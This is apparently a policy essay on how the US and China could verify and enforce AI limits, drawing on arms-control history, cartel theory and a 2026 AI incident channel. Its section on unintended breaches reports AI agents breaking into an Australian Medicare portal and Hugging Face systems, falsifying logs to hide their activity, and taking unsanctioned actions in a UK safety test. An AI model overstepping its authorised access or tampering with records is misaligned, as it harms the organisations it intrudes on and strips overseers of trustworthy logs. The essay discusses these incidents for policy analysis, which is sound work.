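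The treaty provides ways to settle such a dispute, including on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until it enters into force, and nine of the countries that must ratify it first have not done so. Until then, the signatories have 307 certified monitoring facilities but no right to inspect a site. Researchers are still analysing the data, and *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, a preprint, compares the waveforms of that day's signals. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

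### Which breaches matter

American officials in the Cold War accepted some uncertainty in verification. It had to reveal any militarily significant breach early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side any benefit, but it could miss smaller ones. Under that standard, a few undeclared AI chips would be tolerable, but not a hidden cluster that could produce a far stronger model before the other side could respond.

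By this standard, the five and a half years between the tremor and the accusation matter only if China gained something from the test. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report on the uses of small tests. An explosion that barely starts a chain reaction is useful mainly for safety tests and for checking parts of the design software. Tests below 100 tonnes could also help develop simple low-yield weapons, and tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve warhead designs and confirm that compact ones work.

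The size of the alleged explosion is unknown, however. Setting off an explosion in a cavity in rock, known as decoupling, can make it look 20 to 40 times smaller. A tremor that looks like a 10-tonne explosion could therefore come from 10 tonnes set off without a cavity or from 200 to 400 tonnes inside one. The smaller test would be of minor use, but the larger one could help to design a warhead. The standard works well when a government is sure what happened and unsure whether it matters, but here the government lacks the evidence to settle either question. Undeclared AI chips could pose the same difficulty.

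Even proof of a breach would leave open how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, raised this problem in "After Detection, What?", an article in Foreign Affairs in January 1961. He wrote that detecting violations is not enough, because the political and military consequences determine whether the violator gains (passage reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). In *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Roberts (2001) still called Iklé's question the fundamental one about compliance.

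*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) considers four possible consequences of a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the position it would have been in without the agreement, or go further than that.

If China exceeded a compute limit, for example, Washington could restore its position by restarting its own large training runs, or go further and cut off chip sales. But unclear evidence weakens all four consequences. Other governments won't condemn China over a tremor that seismologists can't explain, and a president who can't publish his best evidence will struggle to justify a costly response.

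### Asking first

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with ambiguous findings begin with the mildest step and escalate only if necessary. They can first ask for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides, which would be used to handling such questions quietly. If the explanation doesn't satisfy them, they can investigate the suspicious site more closely, for instance by checking a larger share of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. The inspected party has a reason to keep its records in order, because such an investigation is a nuisance.

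The next step is for inspectors to see more than the agreement normally allows. A test that usually reports only "pass" or "fail" could report some details. Eventually the inspectors might read the code themselves, but this would remove the secrecy that made the agreement acceptable. In an emergency, they could demand that the party switch off its data centres during the investigation. This would be very expensive, and it would stop a violation only if the violation was using declared chips.

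An investigation can be far more informative than another alarm of the same kind. Suppose an investigation would detect a real breach 90 percent of the time and report a breach 2 percent of the time when there was none. After the first alarm in the example, finding a breach would raise the probability of a breach from 24 percent to 93 percent, and finding nothing would lower it to 3 percent. The American accusation over Lop Nur remains unresolved partly because nobody could carry out such an investigation.

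Baker and colleagues' last option is to impose a partial penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, without waiting for proof. Otherwise a party could commit a series of small, deniable violations that add up to a large one.

### Punishment that ends

There is a well-known argument that cooperation may depend on punishing a party that has probably done nothing wrong, even though this sounds unjust. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels, in which firms agree to produce less so that prices stay high. No court will enforce such a deal, and each firm can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm cheats, but also if customers happen to buy less.

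In their model, the firms return to ordinary competition whenever the price drops below a trigger level, then go back to restraint after a set time. If the trigger and the length of the price war are well chosen, cheating is unprofitable and no firm cheats. Every price war is therefore the result of weak demand, and every firm can work this out. They still have to go through with it, because if they excused price drops caused by weak demand, a firm could overproduce and blame weak demand.

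Suppose two countries agree to a compute limit. Each gains 10 in a quarter when both comply, 14 in a quarter when it cheats, and 4 in a quarter when both race openly. Monitoring has the same error rates as before, and both countries see the result. After an alarm, they suspend the limit for a while and then restore it.

A one-quarter suspension is too short to deter cheating. Cheating gains a country 4 and makes an alarm 50 percentage points more likely, but the country loses only about 5.5 if there is an alarm, so the expected loss is 2.7. If the suspension lasts two quarters, the country loses 10 after an alarm and the expected loss is 5, which is more than it gains by cheating. However, two countries that never cheat will still have an alarm every ten quarters on average and spend the next two quarters racing. They therefore race a sixth of the time because of false alarms and get 9 a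 quarter instead of 10. If they had agreed to abandon the limit permanently after an alarm, a false alarm would probably have ended it within a few years.

Better evidence makes needless suspensions much rarer. If the countries wait for two independent alarms in the same quarter, a two-quarter suspension is still just long enough to deter cheating, and a needless one happens about once every 25 years. If the second source usually agrees with the first, a needless suspension happens about once every four years. Independent sources are therefore worth paying for even if they catch no more cheats.

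Limited punishment is harder to use with an AI limit than with a cartel. The firms in a cartel all see the same price, while the United States and China each have their own intelligence. If the United States suspended the limit because of a secret report, China would know only that it had complied itself and that the United States had stopped. A price war also has few lasting effects, but a model trained during a suspension still exists afterwards, and a race may carry a risk of catastrophe that no later restraint can undo. The arithmetic also assumes that one quarter of cheating doesn't produce a decisive lead.

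When evidence of a breach is unclear, a sensible penalty would be reversible, such as suspending chip licences for six months or doubling inspections, rather than a return to unrestricted training. The parties would also have to agree in advance what triggers the penalty and when it ends. Without these terms, which the Shenzhen understanding lacks, an army that retaliated over a suspected breach would have no agreed way to stop.

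### Breaches nobody ordered

In all these calculations, a breach is a government's choice. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly did things that the organisations running them had not authorised.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

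OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the responsible agency's inbox for public tip-offs. Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. This chronology comes from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI said it had needed the time between discovery and notice to validate and investigate the facts. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had taken "way too long" (both statements are in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The email came 84 days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. For about the first 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently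 didn't know it had anything to report.

Between 9 and 13 July, agents running in an OpenAI cyber test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reported about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials.

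Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible, as its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows. OpenAI asked that day whether Hugging Face was affected. It traced an incident in its own systems on 19 July, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that it was looking at the same attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI went public on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent".

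The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident a week after the attack became public. It ran a cyber test 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped, and had switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. The rate is therefore weak evidence about products in ordinary use. But a tester could easily miss such behaviour, since a run picked at random had a 92 percent chance of showing nothing wrong.

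A party can break a limit that it intends to keep. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to keep AI agents out of each other's government networks, and the portal that OpenAI's agent entered in June had belonged to the Chinese government. If Beijing had complained in July, Washington would have asked OpenAI, which would have answered in good faith that it knew of no intrusion. Washington would then have denied the intrusion sincerely but wrongly, and Beijing, with the evidence on its own servers, might well have taken the denial for a lie.

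The Shenzhen understanding is particularly vulnerable to unintended breaches, because an army that would never permit a major military action by AI might still fail to prevent one. A threat of punishment can't deter an act that nobody chose, but it can give a government a reason to supervise its software more closely. Supervision won't prevent every accident, because a company that runs agents billions of times can expect a few one-in-a-billion events.

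Forgiving every apparent accident wouldn't work either, for the same reason that the cartel couldn't forgive bad luck. A government could order an intrusion and claim that an agent had acted without orders. Its response after discovery may help to distinguish an accident from a deliberate breach. A party with nothing to hide can stop the agents, warn the victim and let outsiders investigate. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) brought in METR, the security company CrowdStrike and the AI research group Redwood Research. But investigators need records that the agents couldn't alter, because the agents in that attack had tried to falsify the logs.

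An agreement could also set a deadline for telling the victim. If the deadline were ten days from discovery, OpenAI would have missed it by nearly three weeks in the Medicare case. But a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for breaches, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. If the deadline started at the breach itself, a company could miss it without knowing that anything had happened. The parties would do better to start the deadline at discovery and require companies to search their past runs regularly.

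## Hotlines, notifications and other confidence-building measures

If a government discovers that its software has broken into another country's network, a hotline gives it a quick and believable way to explain what happened. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet officers watching them might have thought they were going to bomb Egypt, a Soviet ally. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow, a teleprinter link opened in 1963, to explain that the aircraft were going to help the ship.

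Johnson could have sent the same message if he had been about to bomb Egypt. But the Soviet Union would soon have seen that it was false, and he would have had trouble getting Moscow to believe the next one.

Advance notice can also make a surprise attack harder. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states in Europe and North America agreed to announce any military exercise of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead, and to invite observers to the larger ones. An army that wanted to disguise an invasion as an exercise then had to give six weeks' notice or assemble its troops unannounced, which would itself warn other states.

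Neither measure proves that a party is keeping an operating limit.

### When an offer is worth believing

A measure is evidence of compliance only if it is harder for a cheat to take than for an honest party. Suppose American analysts again think there is a 5 percent chance that China is secretly breaking a compute limit, and China then publishes a statement that it is complying. If an honest government would do so 95 percent of the time and a cheating one 90 percent, the analysts should lower their estimate only to 4.7 percent.

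If China instead let American observers visit any three data centres they chose, it would have to stop any secret work, move it or risk discovery. Suppose a cheating government would make this offer only 20 percent of the time, while an honest one would still make it 95 percent of the time. Making the offer would then lower the estimated chance that China is cheating to about 1 percent, and refusing to make it would raise that chance to 46 percent.

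But honest governments also have secrets. If half of them would also refuse, a refusal would raise the estimate only to 8 percent. An expense that falls equally on honest and dishonest parties, such as a lavish summit, gives no evidence of who is cheating.

Many confidence-building measures are useful without passing this test because they deal with accidents. A ship sounds its horn in fog to avoid a collision, and other captains can use the warning without trusting the ship's owner.

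### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and often dangerously. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

The two governments responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It sets rules for how their crews behave when they meet, but doesn't limit how many ships either navy may have or where it may send them on the high seas.

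Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a risk of collision, and those watching a formation must not get in its way. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. The agreement also added flag signals for common manoeuvres, so that a captain could show, for example, that he was about to launch aircraft. As a rule, a navy must give three to five days' notice of any activity on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

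When the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was negotiated, the Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, and the agreement says only that ships should keep "well clear". That phrase is as vague as "major" in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding. It worked for the navies because their officers met every year to review incidents, often with photographs, and gradually worked out what it meant. Between meetings they complained through their naval attachés, which kept most disputes away from politicians and the press.

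In 1985 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two countries had also changed in other ways, so the agreement may not be the only reason. It left gaps too. In 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine collided with the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement covered conduct on the high seas, and the navies disagreed about who had a right to be in those waters.

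It worked without inspectors because the victim of a violation usually witnessed it. A captain with a gun pointed at him didn't need access to a Soviet base to know that a Soviet ship had broken the rules. He could also do the same in return, and both crews were safer if neither broke the rules. In terms of the payoffs described earlier, detection was almost certain, and cheating offered little benefit beyond intimidating the other crew.

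### An agreement for uncrewed ships and aircraft

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, proposed adapting this agreement to autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. They wanted to reduce the risk that such a system would accidentally cause escalation, and the uncertainty about whether a human intended its actions. They also suggested marking vehicles to show how autonomous each one is.

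Rules for drone boats would apply to behaviour that the other side can see. They might specify how far a drone boat must stay from a crewed ship, which radio warnings it has to recognise, and what it does when it loses contact with its operator. A navy could test most of this by sending a ship past the drone boat and watching how the boat responds. It couldn't check a light that means "operator in control" this way, because the boat can show the light while software steers it.

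Uncrewed vehicles would also remove one reason for restraint. A captain who sails too close to another ship endangers his own crew, but a drone boat has no crew aboard. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and one of them struck its propeller. The pilots might have been more careful with a crewed aircraft. The parties to a new agreement could state that damaging an uncrewed vehicle counts as a serious incident, although they would still take its loss less seriously than the loss of a crew.

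### Declarations about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature six weeks before the two navies signed their agreement, went much further by banning an entire class of weapons. It has no inspectorate and no routine way to check whether members comply.

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year, beginning in 1987. They fill in forms about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and since 1991 the forms have also covered defence research, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. In most years, fewer than half of the members have returned the forms. In 2021 roughly 90 of 183 did. A country that sends nothing faces no penalty, and no international body checks the answers.

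The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was one of the three governments responsible for the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. When the convention's members began filing annual forms, the Soviet Union filed them too but kept the programme secret.

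The forms didn't expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, described it after defecting to Britain in 1989. American and British experts found more evidence when they visited several sites in 1991, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The forms still have some value. An honest country's answers make it easier to recognise an unusual laboratory elsewhere, and a false answer is a written lie that a defector can later expose. But the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by filling in a form, so under the test described earlier, a completed form was almost no evidence that it was complying.

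AI limits can resemble either of these cases. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, China can see the damage, just as a captain could see the gun. If an American company secretly exceeds a limit on training, China may see as little as other governments saw of Biopreparat. An incident channel is much better suited to dealing with the break-in than with the secret training.

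### The channel announced in September 2026

The US and Chinese governments described their new arrangement in almost the same words, but the Chinese text uses "AI" where the White House used "super intelligence" (SI), a term it said both leaders had agreed to use. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said they would cover the technology's risks and benefits, according to the statement that Stan quoted. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry called the two measures the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

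China and the United States also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability between the two countries depend less on their leaders.

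The two governments seem to have different ideas about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States and stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

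Bessent described the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, also noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

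The next round of the dialogue was due in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from around 21 November, said that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, had a caption that still described the round as due that month. No report of the meeting seems to have appeared by the start of December, so it is unclear whether it took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the human-control understanding that Bessent announced afterwards is a separate matter, and neither he nor the Chinese account said that the incident channel was working.

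### What the two sides still have to settle

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI, or a market crash. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected both sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

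An incident like the Medicare intrusion of June 2026 would meet Triolo's trigger, but probably not a threshold of serious harm. A low threshold could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them, while a high one would leave out the small accidents they could practise on.

Berkowitz noted that it is also unclear what the notices should contain. A victim would want to know when the intrusion began, which machines the agents reached, which passwords they took, and whether they have stopped. It would be harder to assure the other government that no deliberate attack was under way. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but wrote that it is unclear how either government could give that assurance if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Sending the agents' logs would help, provided the agents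 hadn't been able to alter them.

A government has to learn of an incident before it can notify the other side. Triolo said that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even these steps wouldn't have produced a prompt warning about the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI apparently took about 55 days to notice it.

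It is also unclear who would answer a hotline. Trade officials have been handling much of the two countries' contact on AI. A May analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cited a Reuters report that their trade teams were mainly responsible for coordinating AI issues, and described the teams as a fairly frequent and stable channel. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first AI dialogue had already taken place during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

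A trade negotiator may know the right people in the other capital but be little help in interpreting server logs during an emergency. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the technical staff would need a way to contact their own leader at any hour. They would also need permission to answer calls during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

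Triolo also thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that reports an escaped agent may reveal what its best models can do, and a victim that confirms it saw the intrusion shows how good its monitoring is. The two governments could limit the first notice to the time, the affected addresses and whether the activity had stopped. They could also promise not to use the notice for trade penalties or intelligence, but that promise would be hard to check, and harder to believe if the officials receiving the notice were also negotiating chip exports.

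Few of the experts quoted at the time expected much more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was simply to start talking about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

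### Other measures, from cheapest to most revealing

Besides the channel, the two countries could share test methods, as Bessent proposed. They could also compare what they require of developers before a release, which Abiri wants them to discuss next. Advance notice of large training runs and visits by observers would be closer to the measures in the Stockholm Document.

| Measure | What the other side learns | Cost to an honest party | Would a cheat mind? |
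|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | How the party looks for dangerous abilities, but not what it found | Low, though a method can also help people to evade the test | Hardly |
| Comparing duties before release | What the law requires of developers, but not whether they obey | Low if the rules are already public | Hardly |
| Reporting incidents | What went wrong, as far as the party knows and admits | Moderate, because of embarrassment and exposed weaknesses | Somewhat, since the victim may have its own evidence |
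| Advance notice of large training runs | The planned date, site and amount of compute | Moderate to high, because it reveals companies' plans | Yes, if others can detect an unannounced run |
| Observer visits | The building, its equipment and roughly how many chips it has | High, because the building may also house secret work | Yes, if the observers choose the site |

Bessent's proposal is a sensible place to start because it requires little of either side. If both sides use the same test, they can at least argue about the same result. But even a government that shared all its tests could still train a forbidden model.

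Advance notice probably offers the most benefit for the effort involved. Suppose China announced that a site in Inner Mongolia would use 100,000 chips for a training run in March. American satellites might confirm that the site existed and was large enough, though not what the chips were doing. If a site of similar size then started up without notice, the United States could ask about it. Advance notice works best for very large sites, because smaller ones are hard to find.

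Observers would learn most from visiting a site they chose themselves, but the host has the most reason to refuse such a visit. A visit to a site of the host's choosing would be easier to agree on but much less informative. It would still let engineers from both sides meet, which would make it easier for them to talk during an incident.

### Whether talks take the place of limits

A government can hold talks every few months and call them constructive in order to look busy. People who were worried about AI then conclude that somebody is dealing with it, while the companies keep training models.

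The Biological Weapons Convention lends this objection some support. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American secrets without catching cheats. Members kept submitting their annual forms each April, so they could still point to some activity under the convention. But there is little sign that the forms caused the rejection, since the Bush administration objected to the visits.

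The naval agreement is evidence against the objection. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed their first limits on nuclear missiles on 26 May 1972, at the same summit where Warner and Gorshkov had signed the rules for ships a day earlier. Measures against accidents and limits on weapons can evidently advance together when both governments want them. If McGuire and Chan are right, the United States and China don't currently want AI limits, and giving up the incident channel wouldn't make a treaty more likely.

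The objection is stronger when officials present a channel as if it could verify something, or when nobody can tell whether the channel works. Washington and Moscow dealt with the second problem by sending test messages over their hotline every hour. An AI channel could be tested with regular drills in which one side reports an invented intrusion at an inconvenient hour and both record how long it takes to get an answer from someone who understands the logs.

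## How arrangements without a settlement last or break down

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for now. If he is right, any limit that the United States and China accept will have to last without a settlement, meaning a final agreement that resolves their dispute. Other rivals have accepted limits without a settlement. One of those limits has lasted 73 years, and another collapsed in less than three.

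### Korea's line and Korea's weapons ban

The armistice that stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953 was meant to be temporary. It recommended a political conference within three months to settle Korea's future, but talks in Geneva the following year failed, and the two sides have never signed a peace treaty. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, refused to sign the armistice.

The Korean armistice set two very different limits. It drew a line about 250 kilometres long across the peninsula, from which each army withdrew two kilometres. It also barred both sides, in paragraph 13(d), from adding to their weapons. Either side could replace a worn-out tank or aircraft with one of the same type and effectiveness, but replacements had to come through ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, where teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia counted them.

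The teams saw only what came through those ports. The United Nations Command, the American-led force in the South, accused the North of bringing in jet fighters by other routes and said that the Polish and Czechoslovak members were blocking investigations. In June 1956 it made the teams in the South leave their posts. A year later, less than four years after the ban began, it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by paragraph 13(d), and in January 1958 American nuclear-capable rockets and cannon arrived in South Korea. The accusations were probably largely true, but Washington also wanted modern weapons because they would make the defence of South Korea cheaper.

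The land boundary set by the Korean armistice has survived commando raids, tunnels, the killing of two American officers in 1976, and several North Korean announcements that the armistice no longer applied. Both armies know where it is, an invasion across it would be obvious within hours, and Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. The armistice set no boundary at sea. The United Nations Command drew one on its own, the North never accepted it, and the two navies fought near it in 1999, 2002 and 2009.

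### Three years without nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without signing anything, while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. After two final Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested for almost three years.

Each side could detect a large atmospheric explosion from its fallout, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had proposed a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts, but nobody built it. New American data soon suggested that it would have worked less well than the experts had hoped. American physicists also worked out that a large cavity could muffle an explosion, a method that DiNanno accused China of using in 2020.

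The moratorium also left open what counted as a test. From January 1960, scientists at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos secretly carried out 35 experiments in which a chain reaction barely started, releasing less energy than a pound of explosive. The American government had decided that these were not nuclear tests, without asking whether the Soviet Union agreed.

In December 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but it held off. France, which was not part of the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded more than fifty devices in about two months, including the largest bomb in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while it was still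 observing the moratorium. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but was not ready to begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

President John F. Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspections. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect on their own, and left out underground tests.

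### A treaty that the Senate never approved

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. It capped each country's missile launchers and bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250, and set lower ceilings for missiles with several warheads and bombers with cruise missiles. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. His successor, Ronald Reagan, had called SALT II fatally flawed, but in 1982 he announced that the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

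Each country could check most of the numbers by satellite. The treaty banned deliberate concealment and required visible differences between aircraft that counted towards a ceiling and those that didn't. The United States added a curved fairing to the wings of some B-52 bombers so that Soviet analysts could see which ones carried cruise missiles. Officials from both countries discussed complaints in a standing commission.

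Neither country's record was perfect. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed the treaty, and it never made the required cuts because the treaty never took effect. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden type of missile and encrypting the test data.

For several years the limits barely constrained the United States, because it had no new weapons ready that would exceed them. That changed in 1985, when the submarine USS Alaska was about to begin sea trials. Its 24 launch tubes would have raised the American total of multiple-warhead missiles from 1,190 to 1,214, above the ceiling of 1,200. Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle an older submarine with 16 tubes, which brought the total down to 1,198.

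In May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT II limits. On 28 November the air force put its 131st bomber with cruise missiles into service, which brought the US total of these bombers and multiple-warhead missiles to 1,321, above the joint ceiling of 1,320. The Soviet government said it would stay within the limits for the time being, and a year later the two governments signed the INF Treaty.

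### New START after the inspections

New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone, so inspectors used to check that on up to 18 short-notice visits a year.

Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits and continue announcing missile launches, but would not admit American inspectors, according to Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper. A commentary on the website of the Russian International Affairs Council described what remained as good-faith commitments to the limits.

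American intelligence could still roughly track Russia's warhead numbers. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* records the State Department's January 2025 judgment that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, which ruled out a rapid build-up but didn't establish compliance.

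In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). At talks in Abu Dhabi around the time the treaty expired, the two sides reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. Lewis and Stein mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026).

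On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did. On 6 February DiNanno had pointed out that the United States had nuclear weapons in storage that it could use if the president ordered it.

If there was a handshake agreement, its six months ended in August. A source told Kommersant that the two governments were not talking at that point and that Moscow saw no sense in making new proposals. On 1 October Putin said that Russia was open to talks but had received no answer to its proposals, according to Vedomosti, another Russian newspaper. Later that month his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the absence of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and insisted that future talks take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*.

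The debate in Washington was partly about whether to exceed the limits. In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, Balzer (2026) argued that the administration would be right to "upload" warheads, or move them from storage onto missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, had told a Senate committee in February that Russia might be able to upload warheads faster than the United States.

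Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as the understanding on military AI. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and mentioned no arms control talks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China still wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit on its own arsenal.

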